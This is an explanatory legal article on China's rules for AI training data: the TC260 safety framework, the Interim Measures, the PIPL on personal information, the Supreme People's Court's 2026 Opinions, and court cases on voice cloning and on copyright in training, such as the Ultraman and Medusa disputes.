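# Illegal Collection and Use of AI Training Data in China's TC260 Framework

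## What the framework says about training data, and what legal force it has

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and recommends ways to reduce them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Version 1.0's entry on "illegal collection and use of data" covers the gathering of training data. Training data is all the text, images, recordings and other material that developers feed directly into a model, whether in pre-training (the first, very large pass over general material) or fine-tuning (later, smaller rounds that adjust the model for particular uses).

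TC260 names illegal collection and use of training data as a risk but doesn't define "illegal". Developers have to look for a definition in the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), copyright and competition law, a set of 2023 rules on generative AI, and court rulings. The framework is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese law forbids, though it is a better guide to what Chinese regulators worry about and perhaps to the standards they will write next.

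### Who wrote it

TC260 works under the Standardization Administration of China, the state agency for national standards. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes it as the country's key body for cybersecurity standardization. The committee drafts technical documents but does not make law or impose fines.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, does have enforcement powers, and it was closely involved in the framework. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC organised the release of version 1.0 during the annual National Cybersecurity Awareness Week, after TC260 had gathered comments from across the Chinese AI community. According to the CAC's announcement of version 2.0, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, brought together research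 institutes, AI institutions and companies to write the text under CAC guidance. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and that it maintains its influence through updates to the framework instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees the document as a possible preview of technical standards and even regulations. If so, developers have good reason to read it, even though there is no penalty for ignoring it.

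### The four data risks in Framework 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (version 1.0, 2024) sorts risks into those inherent in AI and those that arise from its application. (Version 2.0 added a third type, "derivative" risks, which Geopolitechs' summary mistakenly attributes to version 1.0.) Section 3.1.2, under the inherent risks, covers data and has four clauses.

Clause (a), on illegal collection and use, is one sentence long. TC260 gives two examples of the risk, "collecting data without consent" and the improper use of data and personal information. Both can happen during the collection of training data or while users interact with a service. User interactions matter here because a company may later train on what people type into its chatbot.

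The sentence does not specify whose consent counts. For personal information, it is presumably the person concerned, but for a scraped website it could as easily be the site's operator. The word "illegal" is also stronger than the Chinese heading's 违规, "in breach of rules", which is broader than 违法, "in breach of law", and can include breaches of standards and other lower-ranking norms.

Copyright appears in clause (b), on improper content and poisoning, although summaries often put it in clause (a). TC260 lists "IPR-infringing content" (IPR stands for intellectual property rights) alongside false and biased material as things a dataset may contain. The stated worry is that bad inputs lead to harmful outputs, so the clause treats infringement as a defect in a dataset's contents and does not mention the act of copying. That wording fits a pirated film better than a genuine copy of a novel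 that a developer has bought and trained on without a licence, because nothing is wrong with the novel itself. The clause also covers a lack of diversity in sources, and poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data or plants errors in it to make the model less accurate and reliable.

The remaining two clauses have less to do with legality. Clause (c) concerns annotation, in which human workers label training examples. Incomplete guidelines, incapable annotators and mistakes can all make a model less reliable or more biased. Clause (d) concerns leaks of data and personal information through careless processing, unauthorized access, attacks or deceptive interactions.

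Section 4.1.2 then lists six countermeasures. The right-hand column below pairs each with the data risk that shares its subject.

| Measure in 4.1.2 | What TC260 recommends | Data risk in 3.1.2 on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Follow the rules on data and personal information at every stage from collection to deletion, and secure users' rights to control, to be informed and to choose | (a) Illegal collection and use |
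| (b) | Prevent infringement of intellectual property when selecting training data and in outputs | (b) Improper content |
| (c) | Keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data | None |
| (d) | Comply with data security and personal information rules where training data contains sensitive personal information or "important data" | (a) Illegal collection and use; (d) Leakage |
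| (e) | Use truthful, precise, objective and diverse data from legitimate sources, and filter out ineffective, wrong and biased data | (b) Improper content; "legitimate sources" also bears on (a) |
| (f) | Obey the rules on cross-border data flows and on export control | None |

(Sensitive personal information is information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person, such as biometric, health or financial data. "Important data" is a separate Chinese legal category for data that bears on national security, the economy or the public interest.)

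The six countermeasures only partly match the training-data risks. Countermeasure (b) is broader than the risk it addresses, because developers are also told to avoid infringement when selecting data, which would cover the unlicensed novel. None of the measures mentions annotation, and the only guidance relevant to poisoning is the general advice to filter data. The measure on weapons data addresses a risk that TC260 lists elsewhere, under the misuse of dual-use technology.

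Countermeasure (a) is nearly circular, because its remedy for illegal collection is to follow the rules on collecting data. That would not work as a legal provision, but it is useful in a guidance document because it refers readers to rules that other bodies have made.

### What changed in Framework 2.0

Version 2.0 keeps the overall structure of principles, risks, technical measures and safety guidelines, with more detail in each part. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by the office that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, picks out three main changes:

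- TC260 added the category of derivative risks, for wider effects such as job losses, pressure on energy and resources, and threats to education.
- It introduced five grades of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious". The grade depends on the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent the system is, and how widely it is deployed.
- It reorganised the safety guidelines. Version 1.0 addressed developers, service providers and users in turn, while version 2.0 follows a system through the stages of its life.

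None of these directly concerns the lawfulness of training data. The grading may even distract from it, because all three criteria concern what a system can do and where people use it. A modest customer-service model could presumably receive a low grade even if its developer had scraped every record in its training set without permission.

The change closest to the concerns of clause (a) is the advice to users not to type sensitive data into AI services, one of more than 30 lifecycle measures that Geopolitechs counts in version 2.0. This would reduce the amount of personal material that reaches a provider through conversations, but it makes users responsible for the precaution and leaves open what the provider may do with the personal material they still enter.

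### Where the framework ranks

Version 1.0 is, as Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, puts it, non-binding guidance. The Carnegie Endowment reports that version 2.0 is not a binding regulatory document either, and the CAC's announcement calls it a "technical document". The framework accordingly carries no penalties. It sits at the bottom of a ladder of authority, which runs from the top as follows:

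1. **Statutes**, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes. The lawyers 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), in *AI 纠纷解决（二）*, name four that govern how companies obtain and use training data: the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the Copyright Law, the PIPL and the Cybersecurity Law.
2. **Administrative regulations**, which the State Council (the central government's cabinet) issues. Its Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, require providers of generative AI services to strengthen the security management of training data.
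3. **Departmental rules**, which ministries and agencies issue. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services belong here.
4. **GB/T standards**, which are recommended national standards. They do not bind anyone by themselves, but regulators use them as a yardstick. Two took effect on 1 November 2025: SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), or GB/T 45652, on training data, and SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654, on generative AI services. (SAMR is the State Administration for Market Regulation.)
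5. **The framework** itself.

English-language coverage can blur the line between State Council regulations and departmental rules. In July 2026 the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, suggested raising the rules on algorithm filing and security assessment to a higher legal rank. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) describes the existing rules as "administrative regulations". The Chinese original, Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), calls them 规章 (departmental rules), which rank one level below State Council regulations.

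Court guidance is separate from this hierarchy. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) set out 24 articles (the 2026 Opinions) to guide courts at all levels in AI disputes, from voice cloning to the use of personal information in training. The Opinions apply existing statutes to new facts. The court issued them as a guidance document, which has less authority than a formal judicial interpretation that judges can cite as the legal basis of a ruling.

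### Article 7 of the Interim Measures

The most direct binding rule on training data is Article 7 of the Interim Measures, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. It requires providers of generative AI services to carry out pre-training, fine-tuning and other processing of training data lawfully, and sets five duties:

1. Providers must use data and foundation models that come from lawful sources.
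2. Where intellectual property is involved, they must not infringe the rights that others hold by law.
3. Where personal information is involved, they must obtain the individual's consent or meet another condition that a statute or administrative regulation allows.
4. They must take effective steps to raise the quality of training data and make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.
5. They must follow the other relevant provisions of the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the PIPL and other statutes and administrative regulations, along with the requirements of the competent regulators.

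Most of what TC260 recommends on training data was already enforceable under the Interim Measures a year before the framework. The framework's call for truthful, precise, objective and diverse data from legitimate sources follows the first and fourth duties in the Measures almost word for word.

Read on its own, the framework makes Chinese law on personal information seem stricter than it is. Clause (a) mentions only a lack of consent, whereas Article 7 accepts consent or another legal ground, and the PIPL provides several.

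Article 7 does not define "lawful sources". Its second duty forbids infringement but does not specify whether training on a protected work counts as infringement. For both questions, the provider has to consult the higher-ranking statutes.

The Interim Measures cover only services that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Where the state has separate rules on using such services for news publishing, film production or artistic creation, those rules prevail. The Measures exempt companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations and public cultural bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank that trains a model for its own staff and a laboratory that trains one purely for research therefore have no obligations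 under Article 7, but the PIPL and the Copyright Law still apply to both.

### The general AI law that China does not yet have

China has no general AI law that ranks above these rules. The Supreme People's Court acknowledged this when it issued the 2026 Opinions and said it had therefore made full use of the statutes already in force.

The government has said several times in 2026 that it wants a comprehensive AI law. In a legislative plan published on 11 May, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress released a more guarded plan the same day. Legal Daily reported that the responsible bodies were to proceed with research and drafting, and that the committee would schedule a review as circumstances allowed. Over the summer a spokesman for the National Development and Reform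 Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, called for a faster legislative process, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised to accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with separate laws on data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remark, noted that the country still had no unified national AI law.

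Three days later the Standing Committee closed its session. It adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, and ratified the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among those adopted.

Chinese lawyers disagree about how harmful the delay is. Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases*, cites experts who warn that the lack of a unified framework is hampering the legal system as AI cases multiply. Zhi defends the slower route in the Legal Daily interview. He argues that AI serves industries with very different risks, so narrow rules can be more precise, while a comprehensive law written too early would end up as vague principles. Meanwhile, court rulings and local experiments can provide the experience a national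 law will need.

That case for patience is reasonable in general but weaker for training data, which nearly every developer needs, whatever the industry. Zhi more or less concedes this. He says lawmakers' first priority over the next three to five years should be the flow of data, algorithms and computing power, including rules for the lawful use of training data. He says this is where rules are scarcest and where their absence holds the industry back most.

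## Personal information in training data

The PIPL covers anyone who collects, stores or uses information about an identifiable person, and it has no exemption for training a model. A developer therefore needs a legal ground for each name, face and phone number in a training set. The law offers a usable ground for information that is already public, and in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court told judges how to apply it to training. The developer needs consent for nearly everything else.

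### The legal grounds in the PIPL

Article 13 lists seven grounds for processing personal information:

1. The person consents.
2. The processing is necessary for a contract with that person, or for managing staff under lawful labour rules or a collective agreement.
3. The processing is necessary to perform a legal duty.
4. The processing is necessary in a public health emergency, or to protect life, health or property in some other emergency.
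5. The processing serves news reporting or similar work in the public interest, within a reasonable scope.
6. The information is already lawfully public, and the processing stays within a reasonable scope.
7. Another statute or administrative regulation permits the processing.

The list has no general "legitimate interests" ground for a Chinese developer to rely on. In the European Union, a company may process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so and the person's interests do not outweigh it. Meta relied on that ground when it began training on Europeans' public posts in 2025.

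The contract ground covers only processing that the contract makes necessary. A chatbot provider can answer a user's question without later training on it, so the user's agreement to the terms of service does not bring that training under the contract ground. XJTLU's *The "Hidden Reefs" of Data Compliance* (2026) therefore advises providers to get users' authorisation before training on what users type.

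Consent is hardly practical for text scraped from the web, because a crawler may copy the words of millions of strangers. Developers therefore rely on the legal basis for public information in Article 27. It allows them to process information that people have published themselves, or that has otherwise lawfully become public, within a reasonable scope and unless the person expressly refuses. If the processing has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, the developer needs their consent.

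Articles 28 and 29 set stricter rules for sensitive personal information, which includes location data, religious beliefs and any personal information about a child under 14. The developer must have a specific purpose and sufficient necessity, take strict protective measures, and obtain separate consent, which means consent to this specific kind of processing rather than acceptance of general terms.

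The PIPL is unclear about whether using sensitive information that is already public requires consent. Article 29 requires consent for sensitive information and makes no exception for public information. Yet Article 13 ends by waiving the consent that other provisions require whenever one of grounds 2 to 7 applies, and ground 6 covers public information. Read literally, this waiver includes the consent required by Article 29. But Article 29 is the more specific rule, and it would protect health information poorly if the protection lapsed once someone mentioned an illness online.

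### Article 6 of the 2026 Opinions

Under Article 6 of the Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions, training on lawfully public personal information is generally not an infringement if it stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. If the effect on the person is major, the developer must obtain consent as the law requires.

The intellectual property lawyer You Yunting (2026) points out in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子* that almost all of this repeats Article 27. The new part is the court's confirmation that the rule extends to training, which matters in practice because cautious advisers had assumed otherwise. Four months earlier, for example, XJTLU had told developers to obtain consent even for scraping ordinary personal information.

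The court's position is close to one the legal scholar Zhang Xinbao proposed two years earlier in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究* (2024). He argued that the purpose for which people publish information should be read broadly enough to include training. For non-public information, he would keep the consent requirement but relax the rules on notice and on keeping to the original purpose. Article 6 does not relax these rules.

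To decide what counts as a "reasonable scope", judges are to weigh:

- the purpose of the processing, and whether it is necessary and appropriate for what the model does;
- the type of information, its sensitivity and its potential effect on the person;
- the setting in which the person made it public, and the uses they could reasonably have expected.

*技术不是“免责牌”* (Jiang Peishan, 2026), an account of the drafting in the court's own newspaper, reports that courts have long found the phrase hard to apply. A member of the adjudication committee, the court's highest decision-making body, wanted clearer rules that would make companies and judges more careful with personal information. The factors give judges a checklist but no guidance on how much weight to give each one.

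According to You Yunting's summary of the court's published commentary, requiring consent for all public personal information would create huge technical and commercial obstacles for developers, but a platform that trains on users' posts after promising not to may exceed the reasonable scope. You Yunting infers from this that a platform that warns its users would stay within that scope, though he doubts that a warning buried in a privacy policy would be enough for sensitive information.

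The commentary says developers should take more care with sensitive information, such as public faces, health details and movements, and judges should assess the risk case by case. You Yunting finds this evasive. He thinks the court would like to treat an ordinary holiday photo as ordinary information and apply the stricter rules only when a developer uses the face to identify someone. The court cannot say so because the PIPL explicitly requires separate consent.

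He also doubts that the distinction would hold in practice. A developer may train a model on faces only to teach it what faces look like in general, but the same model could easily match a face to a name and show that person with a new expression. Often only a filter on the model's outputs prevents this. He cites a leading Chinese video model that freely generated videos of Hollywood stars on its first day and stopped on its second, after film companies protested.

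### What a crawler picks up by accident

The Network Data Security Management Regulations add duties for automated collection. Under Article 18, a company that uses automated tools must assess their effect on the services it visits, and must not break into or disrupt other people's networks. Under Article 24, if a crawler cannot avoid collecting personal information that is unnecessary or that lacks the legally required consent, the company must delete or anonymise that information.

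Anonymising personal information is a demanding alternative to deleting it. Under the PIPL, nobody must be able to identify the person from the information or reverse the process, so replacing a name with a code number is not enough. If deletion and anonymisation are both technically difficult, the company must stop all processing except storage and security measures.

Article 24 matters even for a developer who relies on the legal ground for public information, because that ground removes the need for consent but does not make every scraped detail necessary.

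### One profile, step by step

Suppose a crawler copies a public profile from a professional networking site. The profile gives a woman's name, employer and mobile number, and a company wants to include it in the pre-training data of a general language model.

1. The company first has to establish that the information is lawfully public. She posted it herself, so it is. Had somebody leaked her number, Article 27 would not apply to it.
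2. Next comes refusal. If she has written to the company to object, it can no longer rely on Article 27. A notice on her profile that she does not want AI companies to use it should arguably have the same effect, although Article 6 does not specify how or to whom a person must refuse.
3. The company then has to consider the reasonable scope. Her name and employer are low in sensitivity, and she put them online for strangers to read. The phone number is harder to justify. She published it so that clients could call her, and a language model gains nothing from learning it. It is probably "unnecessary" information under Article 24 of the Regulations, so the company should strip it out.
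4. The last step is the effect on her. One profile among billions in a general model probably has no major effect. A model that ranks job applicants could well have one, and the company would then need her consent.

The company can therefore probably train on her name and employer without asking her, but not on her number.

If the profile also said that she was back at work after treatment for breast cancer, that would be medical information, and on the strict reading of the PIPL the company would need her separate consent. Even with consent, it would have to show a specific purpose and sufficient necessity, which is difficult when a model can learn about breast cancer from textbooks. A judge who followed the court's commentary would instead look at the circumstances, including the audience she wrote for and whether the finished model could connect the illness to her name. The company can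 easily avoid the dispute by deleting the sentence, but finding every such sentence in billions of pages is much harder, and some will get through.

### Voices as training material

Deleting a personal detail does not help when the developer wants that detail, as with a voice. The Beijing Internet Court dealt with such a case in April 2024. A voice actor surnamed Yin had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright in them. The media company gave them to a software company, which used one recording to build a text-to-speech product that used her voice. The product went on sale through a cloud platform and ended up in an app, and Yin then came across her voice in videos she had never recorded.

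A woman whose recorded voice was turned into an AI product sued a media company, a software company, an app operator, a cloud platform and a reseller for 600,000 yuan. The court held that a person's rights in their voice extend to a synthetic version if the public can recognise the person from its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. It also held that copyright in the recordings did not entitle the media company to let others turn her voice into an AI product. The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay 250,000 yuan, and the software company and the app operator to apologise. The app operator, the cloud platform and the reseller did not have to pay damages because the court found that they were not at fault.

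Article 4 of the 2026 Opinions turns much the same reasoning into guidance for every court. Unless a statute provides otherwise, it is an infringement to use someone's voice as training material without consent and generate speech that imitates their timbre, intonation and pronunciation so that others can identify them. Si Yanli, deputy head of the court's research office, described deepfakes as one of the public's strongest concerns, according to Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication*. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that developers can make digital replicas of people only with authorisation.

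Article 4 is stricter than Article 6 because it has no exception for voices that are already public. Publishing free podcast episodes does not give others the right to clone the podcaster's voice. Article 4 is also narrower, because it applies only when the output is recognisable. A company that trains a transcription model on the same episodes falls outside it because the model does not imitate her voice. The company must still comply with the PIPL, which classifies voiceprints as sensitive biometric information.

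### Penalties and proof of fault

Under Article 66 of the PIPL, regulators can confiscate a company's illegal gains, order it to correct a violation and fine it up to 1 million yuan if it refuses. In serious cases, they can fine the company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover and suspend its business. They can also fine the managers responsible up to 1 million yuan each and bar them from senior posts for a time.

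People can also sue for damages, and Article 69 presumes fault. Once a claimant shows that a company's processing infringed her rights and harmed her, the company must pay unless it proves that it was not at fault. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that fault liability is the default for AI disputes under the 2026 Opinions, so the claimant normally has to prove fault. But Article 3 of the Opinions preserves exceptions in existing statutes, including Article 69. A voice actor who relies on the Civil Code alone would therefore have a heavier burden than one who can also bring a claim under the PIPL.

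Zhang Xinbao would let a developer cite its compliance with regulators' requirements to prove that it was not at fault for the sentence about cancer that its filter missed. The court has not gone that far, but Article 3 directs judges to consider the steps a developer took to prevent harm and what was technically possible. A record of serious filtering should therefore help the developer's defense.

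### Refusing a use nobody has mentioned

Article 6 gives people a right to refuse, but developers may proceed unless someone objects, and most people don't know which companies hold their posts. The PIPL requires companies to tell people, before processing their information, who is processing it and why. But companies can do this by publishing their processing rules, and someone whose profile a crawler has copied has little reason to visit the website of a company she has never dealt with.

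In *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径*, Wang Wanqing (2026) identifies this as one of the main practical problems with using public data for machine learning. Wang proposes that developers disclose their training data once a product is on the market, so that people can find out about the use and intervene. That would help, but a list of websites would be much less informative to a person than a searchable index of names, which would itself be a privacy risk.

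The court offers two partial answers. Its third factor protects people who never object, because a judge can find that a use went beyond what they could have expected. The Opinions also make evidence easier to get. Sun Haoliang (2026) notes in *规则转译* that the developer usually holds the training logs and operating records, and that an ordinary claimant can do little without them. Courts can collect or preserve such evidence themselves. If a company refuses without good reason to hand over electronic data it controls, courts can presume the claimant's allegation is true.

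These rules help only people who already suspect enough to sue. Article 45 of the PIPL also gives people the right to request a copy of the information a company holds on them, but they still have to guess which company to ask. You Yunting expects training sets to remain opaque, because the law has no workable answer for faces and voices and the industry will carry on anyway.

### Deletion after training

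Under Article 47 of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), a company must delete personal information when it no longer needs it, when the person withdraws consent, or when the company has processed it unlawfully. A person who learns that the company has not done so can demand deletion, and can sue if the company refuses.

A company can easily delete a person's profile from its stored dataset, but removing it from a trained model is much harder. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights, and no single weight holds the person's phone number, even if the model can sometimes reproduce it. Retraining from scratch without the profile would work but would be far too expensive to do for one person. Researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods that adjust the weights to suppress particular material, but others have often been able to recover it.

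Under Article 15 of the Personal Information Protection Law, withdrawing consent does not affect the validity of earlier processing, so a developer can argue that a model trained with a person's consent remains lawful after she withdraws it. She has a better claim if the training was unlawful from the start.

Where deletion is technically difficult, Article 47 requires the company to stop all processing other than storage and security measures. This works well for a backup tape but is awkward for a model. If the weights contain a person's information, running the model arguably processes it, and the company would have to switch off the whole service. If they don't contain it, there is nothing in the model to delete. Article 6 of the Opinions does not mention deletion, so it gives judges no guidance on which view to take.

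Article 7 of the Opinions offers a more modest remedy. If a model's output infringes someone's privacy or reputation and she notifies the provider, the provider must promptly take measures such as no longer generating the content. Sun Haoliang explains that she does not have to supply a web address, as she would when asking a platform to take down a post, because the model produces the material afresh each time. Realistically, she can get the company to delete her profile from the dataset, leave it out of the next training run and block the current model from giving out her number. The block is the sort of output filter that You Yunting considers superficial. Zhang Xinbao accepts that technical constraints will limit such claims, which is one reason he wants regulators, rather than individuals, to take the lead in protecting personal information.

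## Copyrighted works and scraped data in training

A novel contains little personal information about real people, so the PIPL rarely stops a developer from training on one. The Copyright Law might, but no Chinese statute specifies whether training on a work without a licence is an infringement, and in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court deferred the question. Courts in Guangzhou, Hangzhou and Shanghai have heard closely related cases since 2024, but all of them concerned images that a model produced, and none was against a company that had gathered its own pre-training data.

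### Copying works into a dataset

Article 10 of the Copyright Law gives the copyright owner control over reproduction, which it defines as making one or more copies of a work by printing, recording, digitisation or similar means. A developer who downloads novels and saves them to disk makes digital copies of them. 叶 and colleagues conclude that building a stored dataset this way falls under the reproduction right, whatever the developer does with it afterwards.

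Some argue that a developer could avoid infringing copyright by never keeping a copy. If a computer holds each work in memory only while processing it and then clears it, the copy is temporary, and Chinese law has no basis for treating temporary copies as reproduction. But courts have applied this idea narrowly. A Shanghai court found that a company had infringed copyright when it converted web pages for its users and then kept the converted text on its own server. Developers usually store their training data so that they can clean it, remove duplicates and reuse it, so the argument would help few of them.

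A developer who has copied works without a licence needs an exception. Article 24 lists twelve uses that require neither permission nor payment, including private study, quotation and making a few copies for classroom teaching or scientific research. AI training is not on the list. A thirteenth item allows other uses only if a statute or administrative regulation provides for them. Even a listed use must not interfere with the normal use of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests.

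These exceptions are usually called "fair use" in English, but they are less flexible than American fair use. An American judge can excuse a new kind of use after weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. A Chinese judge is supposed to find the use on the list of exceptions first. The lawyers Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin (2026), in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*, conclude that training does not match any use on the list.

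Courts may be able to permit uses outside the list. In 2011 the Supreme People's Court issued a policy document that allowed judges to weigh four factors, very similar to those in the American test, where innovation or commercial development made it genuinely necessary. Some scholars see this as a Chinese version of that test, while others think judges may use the factors only to interpret the listed uses. The courts drew on the document in a novelist's suit against Google. They allowed Google's Chinese affiliate to show short extracts from her book but held that Google had infringed by scanning the whole book, which should worry developers.

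### The Guangzhou Ultraman case

*Generative artificial intelligence services infringed rights of reproduction and adaptation* (Tse, 2024) explains that Tsuburaya Productions, which owns the Japanese superhero Ultraman, had granted a Shanghai licensing company exclusive rights to the character in China. The licensing company sued the operator of a website that generated images of Ultraman for anyone who asked. The operator used another company's image model through an interface.

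On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held that the operator had infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation, because the pictures kept Ultraman's original features and in some cases added new ones. The court also found the operator careless because it had no complaints channel, did not warn users against infringing copyright and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. The court ordered the operator to block infringing pictures, for example by filtering keywords, and to pay 10,000 yuan.

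*China Trends and Developments* (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026) notes that the court did not decide whether training infringes copyright, because the operator had not done any training. Under the ruling, companies that buy a model from another developer can still be liable for the images it generates, even if they have never seen its training data.

### The Hangzhou Ultraman case

The same licensing company also sued a Hangzhou platform that let users train LoRA models. A LoRA model is a small add-on, trained on a few examples, that makes an existing image model reproduce a particular character or style. Users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained LoRA models on them and published the models, which let anyone else on the platform generate images of him.

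On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributory infringement. It was not directly liable, because users had chosen the pictures and published the models. But the court found that the platform had not taken reasonable care, given how famous the character was, how obvious the infringement was and how the platform made money. According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025), the platform showed AI-generated pictures on its home page and under a heading for "IP Works", which likely weakened its claim to be a neutral provider of tools.

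The licensing company had asked for 300,000 yuan and received 30,000. The court ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and LoRA models but refused a broader request to delete all Ultraman material and data. The company appealed, mainly on its unfair competition claims, and lost on 30 December 2024.

### Whether Hangzhou held training to be fair use

Law firms disagree about why the court refused the broader request. CMS calls the judgment the first in China to hold that training a generative model is fair use, and Ma and colleagues read it similarly. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the court's remark on fair use only explained why users could keep lawful copies of Ultraman pictures on the platform, and did not concern a developer's own training.

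The passage of the judgment that Cai and Qiu quote contains both points. The court first reasoned that generative AI normally uses earlier works to learn patterns from which it can create new ones, keeps the works only temporarily and does not show them to the public. It said that such use "can be considered" fair use in the absence of evidence that:

- the purpose was to use the work's original expression;
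- the training had affected the normal use of the work; or
- the training had unreasonably harmed the owner's legitimate interests.

It added that users might lawfully study or enjoy the pictures they had saved, and that the owner or its licensees might be using the platform themselves.

Ran and colleagues' reading is therefore too narrow, because the first part is about training. But they are right that nobody had accused the platform of training its own base model on Ultraman. The court expressed a general view that training can be fair use and relied on it to refuse a sweeping deletion order, but it did not examine a developer's training and find it lawful. The only models in the case known to have been trained on Ultraman pictures were the LoRA models, and the court had those deleted.

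The view also has a weak basis in the statute. The court considered the later parts of the Article 24 test, normal use and unreasonable harm, without identifying a listed use that covers training. The appeal court expressly declined to comment on the point because the licensing company had not appealed it. The view would not have bound other Chinese courts anyway.

The court's general attitude may prove more influential than its reading of Article 24. CMS reports that the court favoured leniency at the data input and training stages of generative AI and a stricter standard at the generation and use stages. According to 叶 and colleagues, Du Changhui, a vice-president of the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, expressed a similar view at a forum in 2025, saying that courts should lean towards access to data during pre-training and towards protecting rights once a model generates and spreads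 content.

### The Shanghai Medusa case

The third dispute concerned Medusa, a character in the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. A user surnamed Li collected more than twenty images of her, trained two LoRA models on them through a platform's training tool, then published and sold the models. On 3 November 2025, the Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai held that Li had infringed the rights of reproduction and communication through information networks. OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025) puts the damages at 50,000 yuan.

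The court cleared the platform, which had a complaints system, reviewed models before publication and promptly removed Li's models after a notice. The appeal judges added that ordinary attention would not have revealed the infringement. The outcome therefore seems to differ from the Hangzhou case because of how the two platforms behaved and how recognisable the characters were, not because the courts disagreed about training.

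The two courts in the Shanghai case disagreed about when training infringes the reproduction right. According to the case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the district court found that Li had reproduced the character both when extracting the images and throughout the training, publication and use of the models. On 29 April 2026 the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the result for different reasons. It described the reproduction right as essentially a right to control the re-presentation of a work, so feeding Medusa's images into a LoRA model would infringe it only once the model generated something substantially similar to them. The model itself retained a compressed statistical record of the images and would not necessarily reproduce them.

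Treating training as reproduction only once the model outputs a copy is potentially better for developers than the Hangzhou judgment, because a developer whose model never outputs a copy would not need an exception under Article 24.

However, the appeal court's reasoning has a gap. The test under Article 10 is whether someone has made a copy, and a copy on a private hard disk counts. Li's folder of images could reproduce Medusa before any training began. A later court could accept everything the Shanghai judges said about the model and still find that the developer infringed by storing the dataset.

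### Two suits over developers' own training

Cai and Qiu wrote in late November 2026 that existing cases could not settle the legal position of a developer that pre-trains on lawfully obtained works and whose outputs do not resemble any particular work. Two lawsuits could bring courts closer to an answer, because the claimants in both object to what a company did with its own training data.

Four illustrators sued the company behind the social platform Xiaohongshu over Trik, an AI drawing tool that they say was trained on their pictures without permission. The Beijing Internet Court heard the case in June 2024. In Shanghai, the video platform iQiyi sued the AI company MiniMax for allegedly using its films and series to train a video generator. That suit became public in January 2025. Neither suit appears to have led to a published ruling on training by the time Cai and Qiu wrote.

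The iQiyi suit may be the easier case for a claimant. A studio can list its titles and show that it sells licences for them, whereas an illustrator often has to infer that a model was trained on her work because a picture it generated looks familiar.

### What the Supreme People's Court left open

The five articles on intellectual property in the 2026 Opinions leave open whether unlicensed training infringes copyright. According to Beijing Youth Daily's *最高法发布重要《意见》* (2026), Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said that views had differed widely during drafting. Jiang Peishan adds that until the drafters are ready to make a rule, they intend to guide lower courts through reference cases and written answers to judges' questions.

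*最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则* (An Ranran, 2026) summarises the competing arguments recorded in the court's commentary on the Opinions. Supporters of free training compare it to human learning. They say it does not affect the normal use of works and usually does not involve reproducing them. They also argue that developers need vast numbers of works whose owners are widely scattered, so asking each owner for permission would be extremely expensive.

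The comparison with learning is the weakest of these arguments. A person who reads a novel does not copy it, and has normally bought or borrowed it. Copyright has always allowed people to learn from books but restricted copying them, and a developer does both. The comparison works better as a defence of the finished model than of the dataset used to train it.

Whether training affects the normal use of a work depends partly on whether selling training licences counts as a normal use. If it does, a developer who trains without paying for one deprives the owner of a sale. If it doesn't, a market for training licences may never develop, because developers can get the material for free. The court would have to decide whether owners are entitled to sell these licences before it could measure their losses.

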